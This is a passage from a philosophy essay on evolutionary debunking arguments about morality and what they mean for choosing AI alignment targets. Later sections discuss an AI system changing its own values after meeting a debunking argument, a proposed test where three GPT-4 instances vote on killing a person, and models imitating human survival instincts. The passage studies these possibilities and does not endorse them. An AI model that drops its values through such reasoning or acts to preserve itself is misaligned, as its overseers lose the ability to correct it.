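O'Connor and colleagues objected to Kitcher that coherence is easy to achieve, even for codes that few of us would want to live under. Reflective endorsement is a harder test, because the person has to know the facts. Harsh codes often depend on false beliefs, for instance that the gods chose the king or that women can't manage property, and people who give up those beliefs may give up the codes.

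But someone can know all the relevant facts and still endorse a norm that harms him. Korsgaard discusses a knight who believes he must fight a duel with a man who has insulted him. He may be right that refusing would dishonour him. His reputation is his identity, and refusing could damage it as badly as telling a disgraceful lie would. He will endorse the norm if he imagines giving it up by himself, but if he imagines a country in which nobody duels, he may see that he and his friends would be better off there. The second step therefore has to cover both cases, as it did for the woman and her neighbours.

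A harder case is a wife who was raised to defer to her husband, understands how the custom arose and what she loses by it, and says that she would choose the same for her daughters. Williams could reply that the question is whether people flourish under the custom, and that they can be wrong about this. That seems right, but then the standard is flourishing, and her endorsement is only evidence about whether the custom meets it. Street would have to say that the wife is making no mistake if her approval would survive scrutiny in light of everything else she values, including her daughters' happiness. We should be slow to believe that it would. Few people in her position have had a real chance to compare the custom with other ways of living, and her approval would be better evidence if she still gave it after spending time among women who live differently.

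### Where people start

If reflection begins from a person's own values, people who start with different values may reach different results. Korsgaard hopes to show that everyone who reflects far enough will arrive at a shared morality. She argues that people need some identity to have any reasons at all, and that they have this need because they are human. She concludes that anyone who takes any of their reasons seriously must value their own humanity, which is the source of those reasons.

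This does not yet give her a reason to care about anyone else. Consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives you reasons, but apparently not that it gives me any. Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough, and argues that reasons are no more private than the meanings of words. If you hear someone call your name, you will stop, or feel that you owe an excuse for not stopping. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you realize that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop.

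Korsgaard herself raises the egoist's reply that human beings just are very susceptible to pressure from one another. Evolutionary accounts make this reply more troublesome because they explain the susceptibility. People who depended on their reputations in a small band could not safely ignore a neighbour who called out to them. We would have to decide whether to endorse the susceptibility, and an egoist might not.

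Street does not think that valuing as such commits anyone to a particular morality. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula whose only aim was to make others suffer as much as possible. Street accepts that such a person would have reason to torture people, but she thinks that real human beings are nothing like him. If selection and common problems gave nearly everyone some concern for their children and some gratitude for help, most people will begin reflecting from roughly the same values. Moral universals, which made our values look suspect to a realist, therefore give a constructivist like Street grounds to expect agreement.

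She still needs to say whose point of view counts when we judge someone else. Schwartz and Velasco argue that even a simple claim, such as that Ann has reason to buy a calculator, does not follow from Ann's practical point of view or from that of a generic agent. The problem is more serious when we want to say that Caligula ought to stop. This is false from his point of view, and if we mean that it is true from ours, he can agree and carry on.

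### Does anything matter?

Parfit thought that on views like Street's, nothing matters. In *On What Matters* he argued that some things give us reasons whatever we want, and that future agony is the clearest case. He had earlier imagined a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit found the choice irrational. A constructivist has to say that if the man's attitudes are consistent and well informed, he is not making a mistake.

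Street replied in *Nothing "Really" Matters, but That's Not What Matters*. She accepts that nothing matters independently of every creature that values things, but denies that we ever needed it to. A child's recovery would not matter in a universe without parents, but that does not make it matter any less to her parents. Street thinks pain is bad largely because the creature that has it wants it to stop. She imagines a patient who has taken a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. He has good reason to let the leg heal, since he needs to walk, but it is odd to insist that the sensation itself still gives him a reason to stop it.

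This deals with the patient better than with the man who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, since he will want the agony to stop as soon as it begins. Street answers that if we imagined such a man in detail, he would turn out to be so unlike us that we should lose confidence in our judgment of him. Those who share Parfit's conviction will not lose it, and evolution doesn't settle the matter, because selection explains why people hate pain whether or not pain would be bad if they didn't hate it.

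### What a passed test restores

Suppose the woman has reflected and still accepts that she ought to return her neighbour's favour. If moral realism is true and the debunkers are right, her belief has lost its justification, and her endorsement restores it only if reflection can detect moral truth, which is the point in dispute. Under realism, deference to chiefs could also fail the test of reflection and still be a real duty. A realist who wants to restore the epistemic authority of the woman's belief has to rely on replies to the debunkers such as those of Vavova and Shafer-Landau.

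She recovers much of the norm's practical authority. She knows why she feels bound and has decided, with this knowledge, to go on returning favours. Korsgaard argues that the moral facts alone could not have given her this. If a man faces death for refusing to do something wrong, and he doubts whether morality can require this of him, it does not help to tell him that, in fact, it can. A realist may reply that the woman has acquired a settled motive, which is not the same as an obligation.

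If constructivism is true, passing the test of reflection restores both parts of the norm's authority. The judgment that she ought to return the favour is correct because it would survive full reflection, so there is no further fact that selection might have led her to miss. She could still be wrong, since nobody finishes reflecting and her present approval is only evidence of what she would approve of if she did. The norm also binds her through values she already holds.

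Even if one person endorses a norm on reflection, its authority over other people depends on what they value. Suppose a woman who endorses the norm of reciprocity helps her neighbour's son, and he feels no gratitude and has no wish to be trusted, even after reflecting as carefully as she has. She can refuse to help him again and warn others about him, but on Street's view she can't truthfully tell him that he had a reason to repay her.

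## Would an AI built on universal norms inherit the problem?

The neighbour's son got his values from his upbringing, his culture and perhaps his genes, and nobody had to decide beforehand what they should be. The developers of an AI system do have to decide. The values they intend the system to act on are its alignment target, and Dale and Saad distinguish four kinds:

- Psychological targets describe what people want, or what they would want if they were rational and well informed.
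- Procedural targets are whatever values a procedure selects, such as a referendum or a vote by elected delegates.
- Direct normative targets state a moral aim, such as benefiting all sentient beings.
- Indirect normative targets refer to a moral standard without saying what it requires, such as "whatever the true moral theory endorses".

The right target may depend on what the system can do. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its owner might follow her preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

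A value core would consist of the norms that nearly all societies share. Developers in one country who wrote their own moral views into a system used in a hundred others would be imposing those views, but a norm that everyone already holds doesn't need to be imposed. Developers might choose a value core because people hold these norms, which makes it a psychological target, or because they think the norms are correct, which makes it a normative target. Evolutionary debunking threatens the second reason much more directly than the first.

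Even without that threat, the norms need interpreting, because an AI system has no kin to favour. It could help a mother put her own children first, but a system that allocates school places serves all the parents at once and can't put each family's children ahead of the others.

### Two proposals

Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, propose five values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. They start from what humanity needs to go on existing, not from a catalogue of shared norms, though they cite the anthropologist Donald Brown's work on human universals in support, along with Aristotle, Confucius and the United Nations' development goals. The values apply to groups. Humanity needs some people to have children, for example, but no particular person has to.

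Hou and Green think existing targets are too vague. Developers have trained language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but "harmless" means little until someone says what the model must not harm. They propose defining a harmless model as one that doesn't threaten any of the five values. Organizations would then derive more specific principles from the values, and rules for particular situations from the principles.

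*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on an online forum, comes closer to a value core. It concerns AI systems that already have the goal of helping people and are still learning what humans value. The post defines human values as the evolved adaptations that determine which outcomes humans prefer. These include a liking for flowers and for temperatures around 75°F, as well as a sense of fairness. Some serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault, and others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to someone else.

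The post sets moral truth aside and usually uses "should" to mean only that humans tend to judge that people should do something. In reply to a comment, the writer limits the definition to what the great majority of people share, so it does not apply where they disagree. The writer also concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of plausible stories that are hard to test. The definition therefore gives researchers a question to investigate but few answers.

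Commenters objected that human values conflict with one another and include ambition and the desire to dominate, which nobody should want to copy into a powerful machine. They also thought evolutionary psychology would favour loyalty to one's tribe over concern for everyone. The post argues that fairness covers all members of a society, and that global trade has made humanity a single society. But warriors can trade with a neighbouring people and still raid them. Like Richards's argument about the good of the community, the post's argument needs a moral view to extend concern to everyone.

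### The inheritance argument

Someone might argue that a value core passes on whatever is wrong with the norms in it:

1. Processes that did not track moral truth gave people the norms that nearly all societies share.
2. If such a process explains a moral belief, and nothing else supports it, the belief is not justified.
3. So, unless something else supports them, people are not justified in believing that the shared norms are correct.
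4. Building the norms into a machine adds no support.
5. So developers who build them into a machine are not justified in believing that they have given it correct norms.

The first two premises raise the same disputes as debunking arguments in general. The fourth premise is new, and it seems right about machines that copy human norms. A photocopy of a forged will is no more valid than the original, and if a thousand such systems all condemn ingratitude, their agreement adds no independent evidence that ingratitude is wrong.

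Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, explains that a language model learns to predict text people have written, and it picks up their values along with facts and grammar because those values influence what they write. He says that such models have "acquired preferences" but no inherent values, because natural selection did not build them to keep themselves alive. Evolution therefore affects their moral judgments only indirectly, through the people whose writing they learned from. A model has no children or reputation to protect, but it may still share the biases of people who do, because it learned to judge from them.

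Heylighen is optimistic about the result because authors usually express views their readers find morally acceptable. However, many of Aristotle's readers found his defence of slavery acceptable. For much of history, few people could write, and those who could often worked for rulers or priests. A model that learns from their texts may therefore give deference more weight than ordinary people would.

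The fourth premise could fail if a machine did more than copy. If FitzPatrick is right that people can reason their way to moral truths, a machine might do so too, and perhaps find arguments that people have missed. But Street's reply applies here too, since a machine also has to reason from the values it was given.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion matters only to developers who need to believe the norms are correct. An engineer who programs cars to keep to the right doesn't think the right is the correct side of the road. Similarly, a developer might build in respect for prior possession because people can plan their lives around it, or because the system's users accept it. She would still need to think that people's plans or acceptance matter, and a debunker could question that too.

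### Is there anything to align with?

Dale and Saad construct an "ambitious" debunking argument that all our values are products of evolution that do not track moral truth, and are therefore deeply and irremediably mistaken. If it succeeded, nobody could make even a reasonable guess at the right target for an AI. An indirect target such as "whatever the true moral theory endorses" would not help, because choosing it is also a moral judgment.

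An undercutting defeater can remove a belief's justification without showing that the belief is mistaken, so the ambitious argument goes further than such a defeater can. Dale and Saad use the argument only as an illustration, and regard arguments against all values as the least plausible kind. But they think that even an unsound argument can create a problem. They imagine an engineer whose evidence misleadingly supports the ambitious argument, and deny that she should go ahead and build in her own values. It is hard to say what she should do instead, since any reason she has to stop would come from the same values.

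If a less sweeping argument shows that a value is mistaken in a particular way, developers can correct it or use the system only where that value is irrelevant. If the argument shows that our values are only slightly wrong, a system that acts on them might still do acceptably well.

Constructivism may seem to protect the target, since on that view our attitudes determine moral truth. Dale and Saad give three reasons for doubt:

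- Constructivism is itself a claim about morality, and its defenders usually think it true whatever anyone's attitudes are. If evolution distorts our moral thinking, it may distort our thinking about the nature of morality too.
- Some constructivists want to keep the ordinary idea that moral claims are objective and that whole societies can be wrong. The more of this they keep, the more they have to explain why debunking arguments don't apply to them.
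- Learning about a norm's origin might change what people would accept on reflection. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she knew how it evolved. Evidence about its evolution is then evidence that the belief is false, even for a constructivist.

The first reason is weak unless someone can show that selection pushed people towards constructivism, and there is no obvious way to show this. The third is much stronger, because reflective endorsement requires people to know where a norm came from. Constructivism may save our values as a whole, but developers would still need to check each norm. If they included deference in an AI's value core because it is widespread, they could be including a norm that many people would drop if they knew its history.

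Debunking usually makes people less confident in a norm without convincing them that it is false, so developers also need a way to act under moral uncertainty. Suppose a medical system must choose between treating its owner's child, who has a minor injury, and a stranger's child, who has a serious one. If favouring kin is correct, treating the stranger's child is a wrong of size 1. If impartiality is correct, treating the owner's child is a wrong of size 10. A developer who is 95 per cent confident in favouring kin expects a wrong of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 from treating the owner's child and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from treating the stranger's, so she will have the system treat the owner's child. If a debunking argument reduces her confidence to 60 per cent, the expected wrongs become 4 and 0.6, and she will have it treat the stranger's child.

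Philosophers dispute this method. Under one rival, My Favourite Theory, she should act on whichever view she finds most credible, so the drop from 95 to 60 per cent would not change what she should do. Under another, what she should do doesn't depend on her evidence. Dale and Saad think both rivals have serious problems, but they point out that the expected-value method has one too, since it isn't clear how to compare the size of a wrong on one moral theory with the size of a wrong on another.

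### Debunking as a constraint

Dale and Saad argue that even if a suitable target exists, debunking arguments affect what it should contain. If the target is normative, these arguments may rule out some values or lead developers to take seriously views they had dismissed. If the target is psychological, the arguments' effect depends on what people want. If people want AI systems to use the best available evidence, including evidence about the origins of norms, a system that ignored that evidence would not be doing what they want.

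With a procedural target, debunking may affect whose preferences count. Developers might exclude preferences that come from an evolved hostility to outsiders, or find that they had excluded someone for a bad reason. Dale and Saad imagine, for example, that people refuse to count the preferences of digital minds only because our ancestors had no such beings to cooperate with. Beliefs about fairness may also have evolved because they helped people cooperate, which could affect which procedures we should consider fair.

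### Debunking as an obstacle

Even after developers have settled on a target and trained a system to act on it, the system may come across a debunking argument, find it convincing and change its values. A system whose value core consists of universal norms would be especially vulnerable to such arguments, because evolutionary explanations fit those norms best.

Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing debunking arguments from the training data. The premises are scattered across biology and philosophy, and a capable system could put them together. If it noticed the gap, it might infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good.

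Training systems to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since people could then talk them out of any value. Training them to accept only the good ones is hard. A system might learn to reject prejudice against other species because it comes from tribalism, then reject the special importance of friends and family for the same reason. It might also notice that its own values came from humans, who are products of natural selection and often influence others in ways that have little to do with truth.

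The usual training methods don't solve the problem. A system can't just imitate the experts, because they disagree about debunking. It could learn from people's ratings of its answers, but most people have never thought about the question. Dale and Saad recommend systems that resist changing their values by default but let human overseers correct them. They reason that accepting a bad debunking argument could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while ignoring a good one leaves a system no more dangerous than it was before.

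One proposal is that a parliament of AI systems might help. Its members would differ in design, training or instructions, and could act only by voting. The parliament would do nothing without a high level of agreement, so an argument that misled one member would usually lead to inaction. People could later correct mistakes by replacing or updating members.

They imagine a test of three copies of the language model GPT-4, responding as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would give them invented evidence that our belief that premature death is bad evolved independently of any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. This parliament would pass the test if even one of them voted no.

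The safeguard depends on the members making different mistakes. Suppose a bad argument misleads each of the three one time in ten. If their errors are independent, it misleads all three one time in a thousand. But if half of each member's errors come from a flaw they all share, it misleads all three at least one time in twenty. Three copies of one model, trained on the same text, probably share many flaws, including any that the text's authors got from evolution. Dale and Saad propose varying the members' training as well as their instructions, and testing whether debate among them leads to groupthink.

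They acknowledge that a parliament suits only situations in which doing nothing is relatively safe, which excludes combat and driving on a highway. Doing nothing can also let a wrong continue for a long time. A parliament that needed near-unanimity would have been slow to abolish slavery.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks that developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if someone found the true theory, they probably couldn't persuade everyone else by argument, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagreed.

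He concludes that the debate about whether objective values exist matters less for alignment than it seems to, because in practice developers can align a system only with beliefs about value. Shared beliefs help people cooperate and live together, so it may be prudent to use them even if no moral facts lie behind them. To support this, he quotes Greene, who describes morality as a set of adaptations that let selfish individuals gain from cooperation. Joyce and Street use much the same idea to cast doubt on moral beliefs.

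If Gabriel is right, agreement on a norm matters because it shows that people can live under the norm without anyone forcing it on them, so it doesn't have to be evidence that the norm is correct. This holds even if societies got the norm from the same source, because they all still accept it.

The kind of agreement that anthropologists have recorded may not be enough, however. Gabriel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on the same principles for different reasons. His best example is human rights, which some people accept because they think life is sacred and others because rights have proved useful. For AI, people would also have to agree on what the principles mean and still accept them after seeing them in practice.

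Gabriel cites a 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on principles such as transparency and fairness but differed in how they interpreted them, and people from Africa, Central Asia and some other regions had little part in writing them. A value core built on universal norms would face the same problems. Nearly all societies respect possession, but some have treated people as property. A record that a society approves of deference also doesn't establish that the people expected to defer accepted the norm freely.

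Gabriel also considers asking what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. He expects them to want safe systems that leave people some control, and perhaps to insist that AI should benefit the worst off. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a chief or a subject would have little reason to want AI systems that enforced obedience to chiefs. A third possibility is to combine people's views, but the economist Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a few mild conditions.

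Debunking arguments largely don't apply to this approach, because Gabriel doesn't claim that the chosen principles are true. But he does assume that people are free and equal, and that it is wrong for some to impose their values on others. He also wouldn't let a society use AI for oppression, even if most of its members approved, so he needs a standard besides agreement. A debunker can ask where that standard came from, and Boehm's account of foragers who joined forces to control bullies suggests one answer. Gabriel's approach relies on fewer moral beliefs than one that aims at moral truth, but it still relies on some.

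### What human needs rule out

Human needs might supply limits that don't depend on anyone's moral beliefs. Hou and Green argue that it would be absurd to value the opposite of any of their five values. Humans are the only creatures we know of that can make moral judgments, so anyone who valued human extinction would be valuing the end of all valuing, which Hou and Green call a contradiction.

A person can, without contradiction, want a future in which nobody wants anything, just as she can want to fall into a dreamless sleep. Their conclusion requires the premise that there ought to go on being people, which the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom they cite, made the basis of his ethics. Nearly everyone accepts this premise, but it is a moral one, and Street could say of it what she says about the value of survival.

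With that premise, human needs rule out a good deal, including targets that would lead to extinction, cut people off from one another or leave them unable to tell food from poison. Like the functional theories of Copp and Wong, these limits rest on what people need, not on how their norms arose. Gabriel similarly treats human interests, such as health, security and education, as a rough boundary on what AI may do. But he adds that it would be wrong for an AI system to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, even if a society had an interest in doing so.

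Human needs also leave much undecided. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes our moral intuitions as a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes but not others. These intuitions clearly imply that AI should not kill everyone, but they don't tell a society how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. Suppose a village has five possible outcomes, and everyone agrees only that its destruction would be the worst. That leaves 24 of the 120 possible rankings. Two AI systems could both respect the shared judgment and still rank the other four outcomes in opposite orders.

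A slave society can also survive for centuries, so a survival test would not exclude slavery. Hou and Green say their values could support human flourishing if we interpret them more generously, but we would then have to decide what flourishing requires and for whom.

### Do the limits fit AI agents?

Hou and Green acknowledge that their theory centres on human beings. They think another species would have its own foundational values, and an AI agent might too, which could bring it into conflict with us. Wong's reasons for norms of reciprocity and family duty don't obviously apply to AI agents either, since a machine might have no self-interest to restrain and has no childhood.

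These limits still make sense for what AI systems do to people. For example, a robot childminder doesn't need a family, but it should not weaken a child's ties to her family.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* goes further, treating an AI system as a tool, like a beaver's dam. The writer thinks our moral sense evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures, so giving moral weight to a machine that we could instead build to serve us would be a maladaptive mistake. But by this standard contraception is often maladaptive too, and few people think couples who use it are making a mistake. The post presents its advice as prudent because granting rights to powerful and badly aligned machines could be disastrous. This is a serious reason for caution, but it doesn't depend on whether sympathy for machines would have helped our ancestors. Dale and Saad use evolutionary reasoning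 in the opposite direction, suggesting that we might instead need to distrust a bias *against* digital minds.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks we should start treating advanced AI systems as agents. She relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a machine could have beliefs and aims without a brain. She distinguishes three ways AI and human values might come to match. We could force our values on AI systems, they could arrive at the same values on their own, or both sides could accept a contract that benefits them.

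AI agents might arrive at the same values as humans because there are moral truths to discover, or because evolution tends to lead cooperating agents to similar norms. Sekatskaya considers this possible, but not while we use the norms to control them, because independent agents would not willingly keep norms that suppressed them. If AI agents came to return favours because they kept having to deal with one another, they would resemble the fishing villages that separately settled on first possession. This would be evidence that the norm works for such agents, not that it is correct, and they might abandon it if they no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

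Her solution is a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would give humans and AI agents reasons to cooperate. The norms would then get their authority from the agreement, and their evolutionary history would hardly matter. But such a contract, like respect for possession, might not last if one side became far stronger. That side would need some other reason to keep its word. Korsgaard's objection to Pufendorf applies here, because an agreement binds only those who already ought to keep agreements.

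Heylighen would reject her starting point. He argues that present systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because they did not evolve by competing for resources, and that we needn't fear that they will want to rule us. If so, they can't be parties to the contract. But a system can act as if it wants to survive without having evolved to. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out that a language model trained on human text will imitate people's survival instincts and self-interest unless later training removes them. How AI systems got their values therefore doesn't settle how safe they are.

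### Reflection by machine

An AI's target can go beyond what people value now. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one such target, coherent extrapolated volition, which is a form of reflective endorsement in which a machine does the reflecting. As *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* explains it, an AI system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. It would do this for humanity as a whole and act on the desires on which people converged.

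The post expresses doubt that anyone can know whether this process would converge, whether it could converge on only one result, or what the result would be. It also reports that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it.

Convergence wouldn't be enough to show that the result was good either. Yudkowsky's formula also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so it allows them to influence one another. Suppose a chief and his subject disagree about obedience, and in each round of reflection the subject closes a fifth of the remaining gap between their views while the chief's view stays the same. After ten rounds almost nine-tenths of the gap has closed, but only because the subject was used to deferring.

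Extrapolation doesn't avoid debunking arguments either. Idealized people would know where their norms came from, so the system would have to predict how they would respond to that. If philosophers such as Street and Shafer-Landau disagree because they start from different assumptions, knowing more and thinking faster might not lead them to agree.

The post nevertheless returns to extrapolation for norms and desires that no longer fit present conditions, such as our taste for sugar. An AI system could let people eat what they like, act on the tastes they would have if they had evolved among supermarkets, or develop better drugs to control appetite. Evolutionary psychology doesn't determine which of these it should choose. The writer suggests that the system should discuss with us what we would want if we knew more, but perhaps go only part of the way in that direction. The writer also advises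 avoiding irreversible choices, which is sensible whether or not our values are sound.

Discussion has one advantage over prediction. For Street, an accurate prediction of what a person would accept after full reflection would be good evidence about what he ought to do. For Korsgaard, however, he has to do the reflecting himself. A villager who would reject his chief's authority if he knew its history has not yet rejected it, but the system could tell him the history and let him decide.
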